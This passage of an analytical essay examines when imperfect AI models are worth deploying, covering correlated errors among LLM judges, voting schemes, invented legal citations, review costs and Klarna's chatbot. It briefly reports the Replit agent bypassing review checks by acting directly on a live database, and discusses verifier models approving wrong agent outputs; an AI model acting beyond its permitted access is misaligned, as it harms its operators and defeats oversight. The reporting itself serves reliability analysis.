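In the middle column, every checker gets the same 5% of cases wrong, so adding more checkers to the vote can't bring the error rate below 5%. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves that a similar limit exists when every pair of models has equally correlated errors.

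Statisticians describe the loss as an effective number of independent checkers,

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where n is the actual number and ρ is the average correlation between their errors, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones. With a correlation of 0.2, even a thousand checkers provide less information than five independent ones. The formula describes how precisely the checkers' votes measure an average. It doesn't predict how often their majority will be right.

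### How often models make the same mistakes

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges on 400 pairs of responses from RewardBench, where the better response in each pair is already known. Each model picked the better response 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three judges together provide about as much evidence as 1.4 independent ones.

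The judges' majority vote was wrong on 6.7% of the pairs, compared with about 8% for the average single judge. If the judges' errors had been independent, the vote would have been wrong on about 1.8%. On a second test, PKU-SafeRLHF, the same judges averaged 71% accuracy, and their majority vote reached 68%.

Wrong labels may explain part of the correlation between judges' errors, because when a label is wrong, good judges all seem to make an error. If 3% of the labels were wrong and the judges' real errors were independent, the measured correlation would still be about 0.3. Hossain and colleagues found that adding wrong labels hardly changed the correlation among ten weaker judges, but those judges make so many real errors that a few wrong labels affect the correlation less.

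Using a judge from another company doesn't solve the problem of shared errors. On RewardBench, errors were about as correlated between leading models from different companies (0.42) as between three of Google's Gemini models (0.40). Errors were much less correlated between leading models and small open-weight ones (0.07), but adding judges with more independent errors helps only if they are accurate enough. A panel of six leading and five small models got 91.5% right by majority vote, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone.

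An earlier study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), compared the errors of 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

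A builder can look for models that differ more. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared the writing of 38 models by how well a file-compression program could shrink their texts together. They then measured how often each pair of models gave the same wrong answer, on a scale where 0 is the rate expected by chance. The pairs with the most similar texts averaged 0.167 and the least similar averaged 0.086, so choosing models whose writing differs might halve the shared errors above chance but wouldn't eliminate them.

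A majority vote can also be less accurate than the best single model. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro alone answered 90.5% correctly, while a majority vote of all 15 got 84.3%. When models failed, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. *Hidden Clones* (2026) describes a similar effect among 17 models that answer questions about images. Five of them belonged to one family, and on some questions their shared errors helped outvote the best model's right answer.

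### Models that judge an agent's work

Judging an agent is harder than choosing between two responses, because the judge has to follow a long record of actions. Fan and colleagues had 20 models label each step of the AgentProcessBench runs as right, neutral or wrong, and compared the labels with those of human experts. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview with reasoning, agreed with the experts on 81.6% of steps, but correctly identified the first wrong step, or the absence of one, in only 65.8% of runs. The models are from early 2026, and newer ones probably do better.

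The judges also accepted too many wrong outputs. This matters when a scaffold has the agent retry until a judge accepts the result. Suppose a judge accepts 20% of wrong outputs, and the agent can't do the task at all. After four attempts, the chance that the judge has accepted a wrong output is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%, and after ten attempts it is 89%. An exact check would reject every wrong output, so extra attempts would only use more time and money.

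Fan and colleagues measured how a judge's mistakes affect the success rate when it chooses among eight attempts at each GAIA task. At least one attempt succeeded on 77.4% of the tasks. Taking the majority answer gave a success rate of 49.1%. The best judge, which assessed both the result and the steps, raised that to 64.2%, but one of the weaker judges lowered it to 35.9%. The percentages seem to come from only about 50 tasks, so small differences between methods mean little.

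A judge also tends to accept mistakes it would make itself. When Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for marking others, models weaker than the judge scored too high, especially those from the same company. Stronger models scored too low, because their right answers didn't match the key where the key was wrong.

The information a verifier is given may matter as much as which model it is. In 44 of the 95 failed runs in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, some form of verification approved something wrong. The original fault was an invented fact in 16 of those 44 runs and a garbled handoff, such as a manager passing on the wrong task, in 6. A verifier that reads only the agent's report can't detect either fault. It needs the tool's actual output to catch an invented fact and the user's original request to catch a garbled handoff.

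The study estimates that an independent judge could have caught the fault in 74% of the failed runs by reading the evidence the agents had ignored. This figure is an annotator's opinion, since nobody reran the tasks with such a judge.

### A million steps without an error

Voting works much better when a task consists of tiny steps that each have one right answer. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tried voting on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves (2²⁰ − 1). A model that gets 99.9% of moves right has practically no chance of making that many in a row without an error.

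Their system, MAKER, handles each move as follows:

1. The software gives the model a fresh prompt with a strategy for solving the puzzle, the current position of the discs and the previous move.
2. The model replies with the next move and the position that results.
3. The software discards the reply if it is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format.
4. The software counts each remaining reply as a vote and keeps asking until one answer is k votes ahead of every other.
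5. The winning position goes into the prompt for the next move.

Suppose each vote is right with probability p, and all the wrong votes go to a single rival answer, which is the worst case. The right answer then wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

If one vote in 1,000 is wrong and the winning move must lead by two votes, the chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves without an error is 35%. With a lead of three, it is 99.9%. Raising the required lead by one vote makes a wrong move about 1,000 times less likely, so a task 1,000 times as long needs a lead only one vote larger. For a task of s steps, the required lead grows in proportion to ln(s), and the total number of votes in proportion to s × ln(s).

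This depends on voting after every move. If each vote covered 1,000 moves, a model with 99% accuracy per move would rarely produce the right sequence, and the cost would be more than 10,000 times as high by Meyerson and colleagues' formula.

With a lead of three, GPT-4.1 mini, a small non-reasoning model, made every move in the puzzle correctly. The run took more than three million calls to the model.

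Some errors were still correlated, and one move needed 18 rounds of voting. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. Discarding long and badly formatted replies hardly changed average accuracy, because there were few of them, but it greatly reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

Few office jobs meet the conditions that made this possible. The prompt supplied a working strategy, so the model only had to carry it out. The model needed only the position of the discs and the previous move, whereas a support agent may need the whole conversation and the customer's history. Software can instantly check whether two moves are identical, but two good replies to a customer will differ in wording, so comparing them requires another judge.

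Voting also requires the right answer to be more likely than any wrong one. If a model's most likely answer for the length of a guarantee is wrong, voting will confirm the error. Kalai and colleagues' consistency check similarly missed errors that the model made twice.

Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short program could solve the puzzle, and say they chose it to test long sequences of steps. The same will often be true of business tasks that fit the method, because if someone can write down the procedure, describe the full state at each step and compare results exactly, ordinary software can probably handle much of the task. The researchers have started on the harder problem of getting models to split up a task themselves, with promising early results on multiplying large numbers.

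### Errors that reviewers could have caught

People should make useful second checkers, because their errors overlap less than those of models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. Among human forecasters, the correlation is typically 0.1 to 0.3. But people have to look for errors to catch them, and many evidently sign documents without doing so.

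Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions in cases where AI invented material, mostly fake citations. eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) reports that the database grew from 149 cases in June 2025 to 690 that December. By 23 November 2026 it had 2,334, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

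The number of new cases has been falling. Charlotin recorded 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the first eight weeks of the fourth. He attributes the decline mostly to better models and tools, and he doesn't consider the total large. We can't calculate an error rate from the database, because it includes only cases where a court noticed the problem and nobody knows how many filings used AI. Hicks (2026) points out in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most of the cases involve people representing themselves.

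Part of the fall may reflect errors that are harder to notice. Anyone can look up whether a case exists, and Free Law Project, the organisation Hicks writes for, offers free tools for this. Software can also search a court's opinion for a quotation. But Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* warns that searching a legal database won't show that a real case fails to support the argument. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) cites a US appeals court's observation in February 2026 that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or false statements of law.

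A review can leave errors in a document even after someone has reported a problem. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the Delaware case *Leiske v. Kidd*, in which a lawyer learned that quotations in his brief did not exist. His correction removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. He chaired the AI subcommittee at his firm, which had an AI policy and had given training to over 200 staff. In a sanctions order of 13 November 2026, the court required him to pay $2,500 personally but did not penalise the firm.

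Other lawyers have repeated their mistakes after being challenged. In a New York foreclosure appeal described in NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage*, the opposing lawyers spotted six invented cases in the opening brief. The reply brief contained an admission of "a serious error" and more cases that didn't exist, bringing the total across the papers to 23 fake citations. TechNewsWorld reports that two US federal judges also withdrew opinions written with the help of AI after lawyers found invented citations in them.

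Large consultancies have published similar errors. Deloitte Australia had to refund part of a A$440,000 government contract because its report contained invented court rulings and academic references. The Taiwanese commentary *AI幻覺問題真的解決了嗎* (張, 2026) describes another case, a KPMG report on AI agents. GPTZero, which detects AI-written text, found that only 5 of the report's 45 citations pointed correctly to their sources. The others were misleading, partly invented or too vague to trace, and KPMG withdrew the report. Looking up all 45 citations would have taken an hour and a half at two minutes each.

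### Trust, and the time that checking takes

Melendez (2026), in *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*, attributes such failures to people trusting AI instead of checking its work. One likely reason they trust it is that a wrong answer can look as good as a right one. Manrique and colleagues also had their 15 models answer questions about Colombian law in free text, without search. Models whose answers seemed more relevant to the question tended to be less accurate (rank correlation −0.46). Only about half of the legal rules they cited were correct. A reviewer who skims an answer to see whether it addresses the question would learn little about whether it is true.

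People can resist a model's suggestions under the right conditions. The experts who labelled the AgentProcessBench runs could see labels suggested by three models. But they had passed a test, had been told to verify every step themselves, and worked in independent pairs. Their final labels matched each model's only 67% to 72% of the time.

Fan and colleagues measured the suggestions' influence by having a separate group relabel 100 runs without seeing them. The new labels agreed with the original ones on 84% of steps, while the original pairs of labelers had agreed with each other on 89%. Some of that difference may exist because two people who see the same suggestion are more likely to agree, but any such effect was small.

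Few workplaces review documents this carefully, and deadlines make careful review harder. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware case in which a judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over a brief that cited invented legal authorities. One of them said he had received the brief at the last minute.

Suppose a reviewer needs five minutes to open a source and read the relevant passage. A memo with 40 citations then takes more than three hours to check. If one citation in ten is wrong, the reviewer finds an error about every 50 minutes. If a better model gets only one in 200 wrong, the reviewer finds one about every 17 hours and will be tempted to stop looking. But the memo would still have an 18% chance of containing at least one error. Checking only ten of the 40 citations would save more than two hours but, if the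 memo had one bad citation, would miss it three times out of four.

Software can confirm within seconds that all 40 sources exist and contain the quoted words. The reviewer can then spend the three hours checking whether each source supports the claim.

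## When an imperfect model is still worth using

If a lawyer needs three hours to fully review a memo drafted by a model, the model saves time only if the lawyer would have taken longer to write the memo without it. It saves time on a memo that would have taken two days, but not on one the lawyer could have written in three hours.

A model can be worth using even if it makes errors, because the alternative, usually a person, also costs money and makes mistakes. The error tolerance of a use is the highest error rate at which the model is still the better choice. A use is viable if

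running cost + cost of checking + (remaining error rate × average damage) < full cost of the alternative.

The remaining error rate is the share of outputs that are still wrong after checking. The damage includes every loss a mistake causes, such as refunds, staff time and lost customers. The full cost of the alternative includes the damage from its own errors.

### A request that costs $5 to handle

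Suppose handling a customer's request costs $5 with a person and $0.50 with a model. Ignoring checks and human errors, the model saves $4.50 per request. If a mistake costs $50, the model breaks even at an error rate of 4.50/50, or 9%. If a mistake costs $500, the break-even rate is 0.9%.

Human errors raise these limits. If staff get 2% of requests wrong and their mistakes cost as much as the model's, both limits rise by two percentage points, to 11% and 2.9%. Staff errors then account for most of the limit in the $500 case, so a business that has never measured its staff's error rate can't work out what error rate to accept from a model.

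Now suppose the model gets 5% of requests wrong, and ignore human errors again. The business adds a check that costs v per request and catches a share c of the wrong answers, and a person redoes each of those for $5. If D is the damage from a mistake, the cost per request is

0.50 + v + 0.05 × c × 5 + 0.05 × (1 − c) × D.

| Check | Cost per request if a mistake costs $50 | Cost per request if a mistake costs $500 |
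|---|---|---|
| None | $3.00 | $25.50 |
| $1, catches 90% | $1.98 | $4.23 |
| $3, catches 90% | $3.98 | $6.23 |
| $3, catches 99% | $3.77 | $4.00 |

When a mistake costs $500, adding the $1 check lowers the model's cost to $4.23, below the $5 that a person charges. If the check caught only 80% of errors, the cost would be $6.70 and the person would be cheaper. False alarms also raise the cost, because a person redoes the right answers that the check rejects. If the check rejected a fifth of the right answers, the cost would rise to about $5.18, which is also more than the person charges.

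When a mistake costs $50, the model is viable without a check. Adding the $3 check that catches 90% of errors removes about half of the saving, and a $4.50 check removes all of it, even if it catches every error.

### What review does to the savings

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, applied a similar formula to professional work. On 220 tasks from 44 occupations, experts compared models' work with that of human professionals. The researchers then assumed that an expert reviews the model's output and does the whole task again if the output isn't good enough:

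expected cost = model cost + review cost + (1 − w) × human cost,

where w is the share of tasks on which experts preferred the model's work. An average task cost $361 by hand and $86 to review. GPT-5's own cost was under a dollar, which made it look 474 times cheaper than a person. But experts preferred its work on only 39% of tasks, and after review and rework it was only 1.18 times cheaper. GPT-4o won on 12.5% of tasks, so using it cost more than doing the work by hand.

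By this formula, a model has to win on about 24% of tasks (86/361) for the savings to cover the cost of reviewing its work. Even a free model that always won would be only 4.2 times cheaper than a person, because an expert would still review every output. Models newer than GPT-5 would probably win more often, but that ceiling would rise only if their work were quicker to review.

The estimate is harsh on GPT-5 because it leaves out human errors and treats every losing output as worthless, although experts most often rated those outputs acceptable but weaker than the human version. But it also leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. Experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's failures as catastrophic, which is up to 2% of all tasks. If reviewers missed one in ten of these, and each missed mistake caused an average loss of about $30,000, the losses would cancel the saving of $54 per task.

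A business can spend less time on review by checking several steps at once. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a worker who instructs an AI, checks the result and repeats until it succeeds. If each attempt takes t minutes and succeeds with probability q, the expected time is t/q, and using AI saves time when t/q is less than the time the work takes by hand.

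Suppose a job has three steps, each of which takes 20 minutes by hand. An attempt with AI takes 5 minutes, whether it covers one step or all three, and the AI succeeds at each step 90% of the time. Checking every step and retrying the ones that fail takes an average of 3 × 5/0.9, or 16.7 minutes, for the whole job. Checking only the final result, and redoing the whole job if it is wrong, takes an average of 5/0.9³, or 6.9 minutes. If the AI succeeded at each step only half the time, checking only the final result would be slower, at 40 minutes compared with 30 for checking every step.

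Checking only the final result works if the worker can recognise every failure in it and a failed attempt wastes nothing but time. A step that only a person can do interrupts the sequence of AI steps and adds another review. Consistent with this, Demirer and colleagues found that AI does a smaller share of the work in occupations where the steps suited to it are scattered.

### When checking stops paying

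A sufficiently accurate model isn't worth checking at all. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, gives a formula for the error rate below which this is true:

threshold = average time to find an error / (damage from a missed error − time to repair a found one).

If a reviewer takes an average of 5 minutes to find an existing error, a repair takes 10 minutes, and a missed error causes 600 minutes of later work, the threshold is 5/590, or about 0.85%.

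In Lijo's model, improving the AI makes the work faster but no more accurate until the AI's error rate falls below the threshold. Up to that point, a reviewer who weighs these costs correctly spends less time checking as the AI improves, by just enough that errors still get through at a rate of 0.85%. Making errors easier to find, for example by linking each figure to its source, lowers the threshold. The exact result depends on a simplified model of how people search for errors.

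A business also has to show that the error rate is low enough. If a reviewer checks n outputs and finds no errors, the business can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/n. For a threshold of 0.85%, the reviewer would need to check 352 drafts of the same kind of work and find no errors.

Stopping checks too early can look like a productivity gain. By Lijo's formula, a reviewer who thinks the AI makes a tenth as many errors as it does can save 12 minutes of checking per task but cause 45 minutes of extra work later. Lijo tested this with an AI reviewer that compared drafts with company filings. When the prompt gave a tenth of the true error rate instead of the true rate, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each draft and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of drafts, up from none. Human reviewers may respond differently.

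The person who decides how much to check an AI's work may not bear the damage from its errors. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models workers who can do a task themselves, delegate it to AI and check the result, or delegate it without checking. A tiny difference in a worker's ability to spot errors can change which option is best for that worker. Some workers then rationally skip checks their employer would want, even if they know exactly how often the AI fails.

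### What an average hides

The viability condition uses an average error rate and an average cost per mistake, and both can be misleading. If one request in 10,000 causes a loss of $100,000, that adds $10 to the average cost of a request, twice what a person charges to handle it. Yet a test of 1,000 requests has a 90% chance of including no such error. And if a single loss could bankrupt the business, a favourable average is a weak reason to use the model.

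The average leaves out errors that nobody notices. If customers report only one wrong bill in four, the true error rate is four times the recorded one. Unnoticed errors can also cost more over time. For example, a wrong tax code in a supplier's record makes every invoice from that supplier wrong until someone finds the mistake.

Errors can also reach all customers at once. An error rate of 1% on 10,000 requests a day could mean about 100 scattered mistakes every day, or none for 99 days and then 10,000 in one day, when the refund rules change and the model consistently misapplies the new ones. A support team could handle 100 mistakes a day but not 10,000. Employees are less likely to all fail at once, because they rarely misread a rule in the same way at the same time.

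Unpredictable errors cost more than predictable ones. If a model fails on 10% of requests, all of them in one language, staff can handle those requests, and the average cost is $0.95 per request. If the failures could be anywhere, the business has to check every answer. When each check costs $3 and catches every error, the average rises to $4.00.

### Sending only the doubtful cases to people

Most failures fall between these extremes, and a model's stated confidence may help find them. Suppose a model gets 50 of 1,000 requests wrong, and each mistake costs $500. Staff redo the 200 answers with the lowest confidence, at $5 each, and make no mistakes.

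| | Confidence is informative | Confidence is uninformative |
|---|---|---|
| Errors among the 200 doubtful answers | 45 | 10 |
| Errors that reach customers | 5 | 40 |
| Model and staff costs | $1,500 | $1,500 |
| Damage | $2,500 | $20,000 |
| Total per request | $4.00 | $21.50 |

When the model's confidence is informative, the product costs less than the $5 per request that staff would charge to handle everything. The informative column corresponds to a discrimination score of about 0.87 if the model only marks each answer as doubtful or not. All the agents in Princeton's tracker scored lower, so they would generally have to send more cases to people to keep the number of missed errors as low.

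*The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) measured how much review routing can save. Four models did six kinds of document work common in financial firms, such as extracting a fund's terms and reconciling accounts. Ahuja set the confidence threshold on half the cases and tested it on the rest, aiming to leave at most 1% of the output wrong.

Without confidence levels from the models, people had to review all of the output. Requiring the models to give sources and confidence levels reduced the share people had to review to 49%, and the remaining errors stayed within the limit in 17 of 20 combinations of model and task. Having the models check their own output reduced the share to 44%, but took almost twice as long and met the limit in only 16 combinations.

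The saving depends on the task. Models extracted fixed fields without errors, but on summaries of real filings, their confidence barely distinguished correct summaries from incorrect ones (a discrimination score of 0.52). The study was small, and most of its documents were synthetic and cleaner than real ones, so a working product would probably need more review.

### Assisting a person and replacing one

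When a product assists a person instead of replacing them, that person can reject its output before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but is unacceptable working alone. They credit human review for the wide adoption of coding assistants despite their imperfect reliability.

A model that is wrong most of the time can still be a useful assistant if its output is quick to check. If a programmer needs 5 seconds to read a suggestion and a good one saves 60 seconds of typing, the suggestions save time overall as long as more than one in twelve is right. Variation in the output can even help with brainstorming, where a tool that always gave the same ideas would be of little use. But users have to check what the model produces, and the lawyers who filed invented citations evidently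 did not.

Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan say in *New Paper* that agents working alone in high-stakes settings need to be 99.9% to 99.999% accurate. In the $5 example without checks or human errors, those accuracies would break even if each mistake cost $4,500 and $450,000, respectively. The range is their judgment, and a much lower standard would be justified if mistakes were cheap.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, classify work by how much it costs to automate and to verify. They note that the first widely used AI products, such as chat, images and short pieces of code, produced output that people could check in seconds. The dangerous category in their scheme is work that is cheap to automate but too expensive to verify. Firms have an incentive to automate it anyway, because they keep the savings while other people bear some of the damage.

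The seriousness of a mistake and whether anyone can undo it also matter to a builder. The table roughly classifies some typical uses.

| Use | Cost of a mistake | Checking | Undoing a mistake | Suitable role for the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggesting code | Low if caught | Quick, with tests | Easy before release | Assist |
| Sorting emails by topic | Low | Quick | Easy | Replace |
| Copying invoice details | Moderate | Quick, against the original | Easy before payment | Replace, with doubtful cases sent to staff |
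| Paying small refunds | Limited by a cap | Code can check the amount | Hard after payment | Replace, within the cap |
| Drafting a legal memo | High | Slow | Hard after filing | Assist |
| Recommending a drug dose | Possibly fatal | Needs a professional | Often impossible | Assist a professional |
| Deleting live records | High | Possible before the command runs | Only from a backup | Propose, with a person's approval |

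The same model can be reliable enough for one job in a company but not for another. A shop might let it sort every email without supervision but require approval before it deletes a customer's account.

### How aviation and industry set limits

Safety engineers also decide how much error to tolerate based on the damage a failure would do. For example, the US Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) gives approximate limits for failures in the systems of large aircraft.

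| Severity | Effect on passengers | Highest probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit |
| Minor | Physical discomfort | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths | 1 in 1 billion |

The entertainment system belongs in the first row, although it flies on the same aircraft as the controls.

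Some industrial limits on failure look much easier to meet. Pepperl+Fuchs, a maker of industrial safety equipment, lists four safety integrity levels for emergency systems that a plant needs no more than once a year. The lowest level allows up to one dangerous failure in 10 uses, and the highest up to one in 10,000. Many language models succeed on more than nine in ten attempts at some tasks, but they run far more often. An emergency system that runs once a year and fails one time in 10 fails about once a decade, while an agent that handles 1,000 requests a day fails every ten days on average, even if it fails on only one request in 10,000.

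Engineers can't show by testing alone that a system meets the strictest aviation limit of less than one failure in a billion hours. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about three billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years of continuous flight. Engineers instead combine the known failure rates of parts with an analysis of how failures can occur together. If two independent parts each have a one-in-100,000 chance of failing in a given hour, the chance that both fail in that hour is one in 10 billion.

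The FAA also requires that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, and it advises engineers to consider undetected failures and failures with a common cause. A second language model is a weak backup by this standard because language models make many of the same errors.

A builder who can't show that a model's failures are rare enough can still limit the damage from them. If a shop lets a model issue refunds through a tool that caps each one at £50, a wrong refund costs the shop at most £50. If the tool also stops after £2,000 of refunds in a day, a mistake that affects every customer costs at most £2,000 before someone has to look at it.

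## What deployed products have shown

Companies rarely publish how often their models make mistakes or what those mistakes cost, so outsiders can only roughly test whether a deployed product is worth using. Coding assistants are the easiest case, because programmers had ways of catching one another's errors long before models wrote code.

### Code that a maintainer would merge

A programmer normally submits a change as a pull request, a proposal to merge it into the project's main code. Automatic tests run on the change, a colleague reads it, and version control software keeps every earlier state so the team can undo the change. These checks, which the company was already paying for, can also catch a model's mistakes. The Replit agent bypassed the checks by acting directly on a live database.

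Automatic tests alone miss many problems in AI-written code. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into an open-source project, reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests for tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that relies on automatic tests. They would have rejected about half of the changes that passed. They could reject a change because it didn't do its main job, broke other code, or was poor-quality code.

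*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that tries to measure which code changes maintainers would accept. It comes from Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. More than 20 maintainers wrote tasks based on their own projects and spent over 40 hours on each task. They marked a requirement as a blocker if they would refuse to merge a change that failed it. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero, and any other solution gets a weighted score for the criteria it meets.

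Some checks cover the tests the model writes. The grading software runs these tests on the original, faulty code, where they must fail, because a test that passes there would not have caught the fault.

One task required sending every warning in a program through a single new function. Claude Opus 4.8 sent only the first line of each multi-line warning through the function and printed the other lines directly. The output was the same, but if a programmer later changed where the function sends warnings, the other lines would still go to the old place. The maintainer had made this a blocker, so the solution scored zero.

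Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) has larger tasks and stricter standards than version 1.1. Its reference solutions change 67% more files on average, and it has more blockers. Many of the new criteria test thoroughness. For example, if the request describes a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in a neighbouring part, the model should fix both.

| Model | Score on version 2.0 | Score on version 1.1 |
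|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% |

The two leading models lost 9 to 11 points on the harder version, while the others in the table lost 19 to 27. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the highest in the comparison published with Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

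The share of the model's changes that maintainers would merge may differ from the 49.1% score. A solution that clears every blocker can still lose points for style, so at least 49.1% of solutions, and probably somewhat more, cleared them all. The standard may also be stricter than the one projects apply. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change that the project merged, partly because Cognition's reviewers found flaws in the merged versions.

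Models do better on some other coding tests. On a benchmark of Kotlin programming tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 resolved 75.3% at an average cost of $0.84 per task (Kotlin, 2026). The tasks are different, so the gap between 75.3% and 45.5% doesn't measure the effect of stricter grading. At that price, though, the cost of running the model is very small compared with the cost of the reviewer's time.

Suppose a programmer costs $90 an hour, reviewing a change takes 20 minutes, and 49% of the agent's changes are good enough to merge, with the programmer rewriting the rest from scratch. For a task that takes two hours by hand, the expected cost is $0.84 for the agent, $30 for review, and 0.51 × $180 for rewriting, or about $123 in total, compared with $180 without the agent. For a half-hour task, the agent raises the expected cost from $45 to about $54. These estimates assume that the reviewer catches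 every bad change and that rejected code is worthless, but in practice a programmer can often repair it.

Programmers may not notice when AI slows them down. In a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025, 16 experienced developers took 19% longer on their tasks when they could use AI, but afterwards estimated that it had made them 20% faster. METR thinks newer tools probably do save developers time, but has found this hard to measure because many developers no longer want to do tasks without AI.

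### Klarna's chatbot

Customer service has no equivalent of a test suite, and the customer sees the answer immediately. Klarna, a Swedish buy-now-pay-later company, has automated more of its customer service than most companies have and has disclosed more about the results.

Klarna launched a chatbot built on OpenAI's models in early 2024. Fortune (2024) reported the company's claims that the chatbot was handling two-thirds of customer service chats, was doing the work of 700 full-time staff, and would improve results by $40 million. Klarna also said repeat inquiries had fallen by 25% and the average time to resolve a request had dropped from 11 minutes to two.

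A chat can be handled without solving the customer's problem. The fall in repeat inquiries is better evidence that problems were solved, although some customers may have stopped writing because they gave up.

The staff equivalents are also hard to interpret. In its original announcement, Klarna counted 2.3 million conversations in the first month as the work of 700 people. About a year later, according to OODA Loop, chief executive Sebastian Siemiatkowski said the chatbot was handling 1.3 million "errands" a month, equivalent to the work of about 800 people. That is roughly 3,300 conversations per person, compared with 1,600 errands. An errand may involve more work than a conversation, but the number of jobs depends on how Klarna converts chatbot activity into staff.

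The accounts Klarna had to file before listing its shares in New York show a less dramatic change. According to Fintech Takes, customer service and operations cost $287 million in 2022, $240 million in 2023 and $203 million in 2024. Costs fell 16% in the year before the chatbot's launch and 15% in the year after. The easiest savings usually come first, so the chatbot may have made the second fall possible, but the accounts can't show whether it did.

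Klarna's headcount is even weaker evidence. Banking Dive reports that it fell from 5,527 at the end of 2022 to 4,352 a year later and 3,422 at the end of 2024, and that Klarna attributed the reduction partly to AI. More than half of the fall came before the chatbot launched. Klarna also outsourced much of its customer service, so many of the people whose work the chatbot took over were never Klarna employees.

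In May 2025, Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that Klarna was recruiting so that customers could always reach a person. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* describes a trial in which staff work from home and choose when to log in, much as Uber drivers do. Klarna hoped that these workers would eventually replace its few thousand outsourced agents. According to Outsource Accelerator, Siemiatkowski said that cost had been given too much weight and that the result was "lower quality".

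Many headlines called this a retreat from AI, including The Star's *Europe's AI poster child Klarna taps the brakes on chatbots* (2025), from the week of the stock market listing. Siemiatkowski disputed this, saying that Klarna was giving the chatbot more work while hiring people for the harder conversations. His later figures support this. On a call with investors in November 2025, he said that the chatbot was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million, according to CX Dive. An analyst at the research firm Forrester told the same publication that Klarna had "overpivoted" to AI. Both can be right, because a chatbot can save money on simple requests even if the company withdrew too many people from difficult ones.

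If the chatbot handled 1.3 million errands a month for the 20 months to September 2025, a saving of $60 million comes to about $2.30 per errand. If a mistake costs Klarna $50 in staff time and lost business, and the $60 million leaves this out, the chatbot is worth using only when its error rate is at most about 4.6 percentage points above the staff's. The reported figures include neither error rate.

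In February 2026, Siemiatkowski said he expected Klarna's workforce to shrink from 3,000 to fewer than 2,000 by 2030. Fortune (2026) reports that he planned no layoffs, because about 20% of employees leave each year. If Klarna replaced none of them, its workforce would fall below 2,000 in two years, so the plan leaves room for some hiring.

Klarna's recent results don't show how much AI has contributed. According to its *Q2 2026 Earnings Release* (2026), second-quarter revenue rose 27% from a year earlier, while operating costs excluding transaction costs rose 16%. Klarna partly credits AI for holding costs down. But revenue also grew because Klarna was lending more through instalment plans, which bring in interest without much extra customer service. wallstreetONLINE's *Klarna wächst rasant* (2026) reports that Klarna reduced its loss in the third quarter, when revenue was $1.01 billion,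 but missed profit forecasts.

Klarna now wants AI to act for customers as well as answer them. In November 2026 it opened a waiting list for an assistant on WhatsApp and iMessage that finds and buys products (Klarna, *From returns to restaurant bookings*, 2026). A wrong answer about a delivery may take one more message to correct, but a wrong purchase involves a shop, a payment and a return.

In 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs, saying that a voice bot had reduced the number of calls. The staff's union said that calls were rising and that managers were answering phones. The bank apologised, said that it had misjudged the need for the jobs, and let the staff stay. It had wrongly forecast how much work the bot would remove, and a more accurate bot might not have prevented that error.

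### Notes from a doctor's appointment

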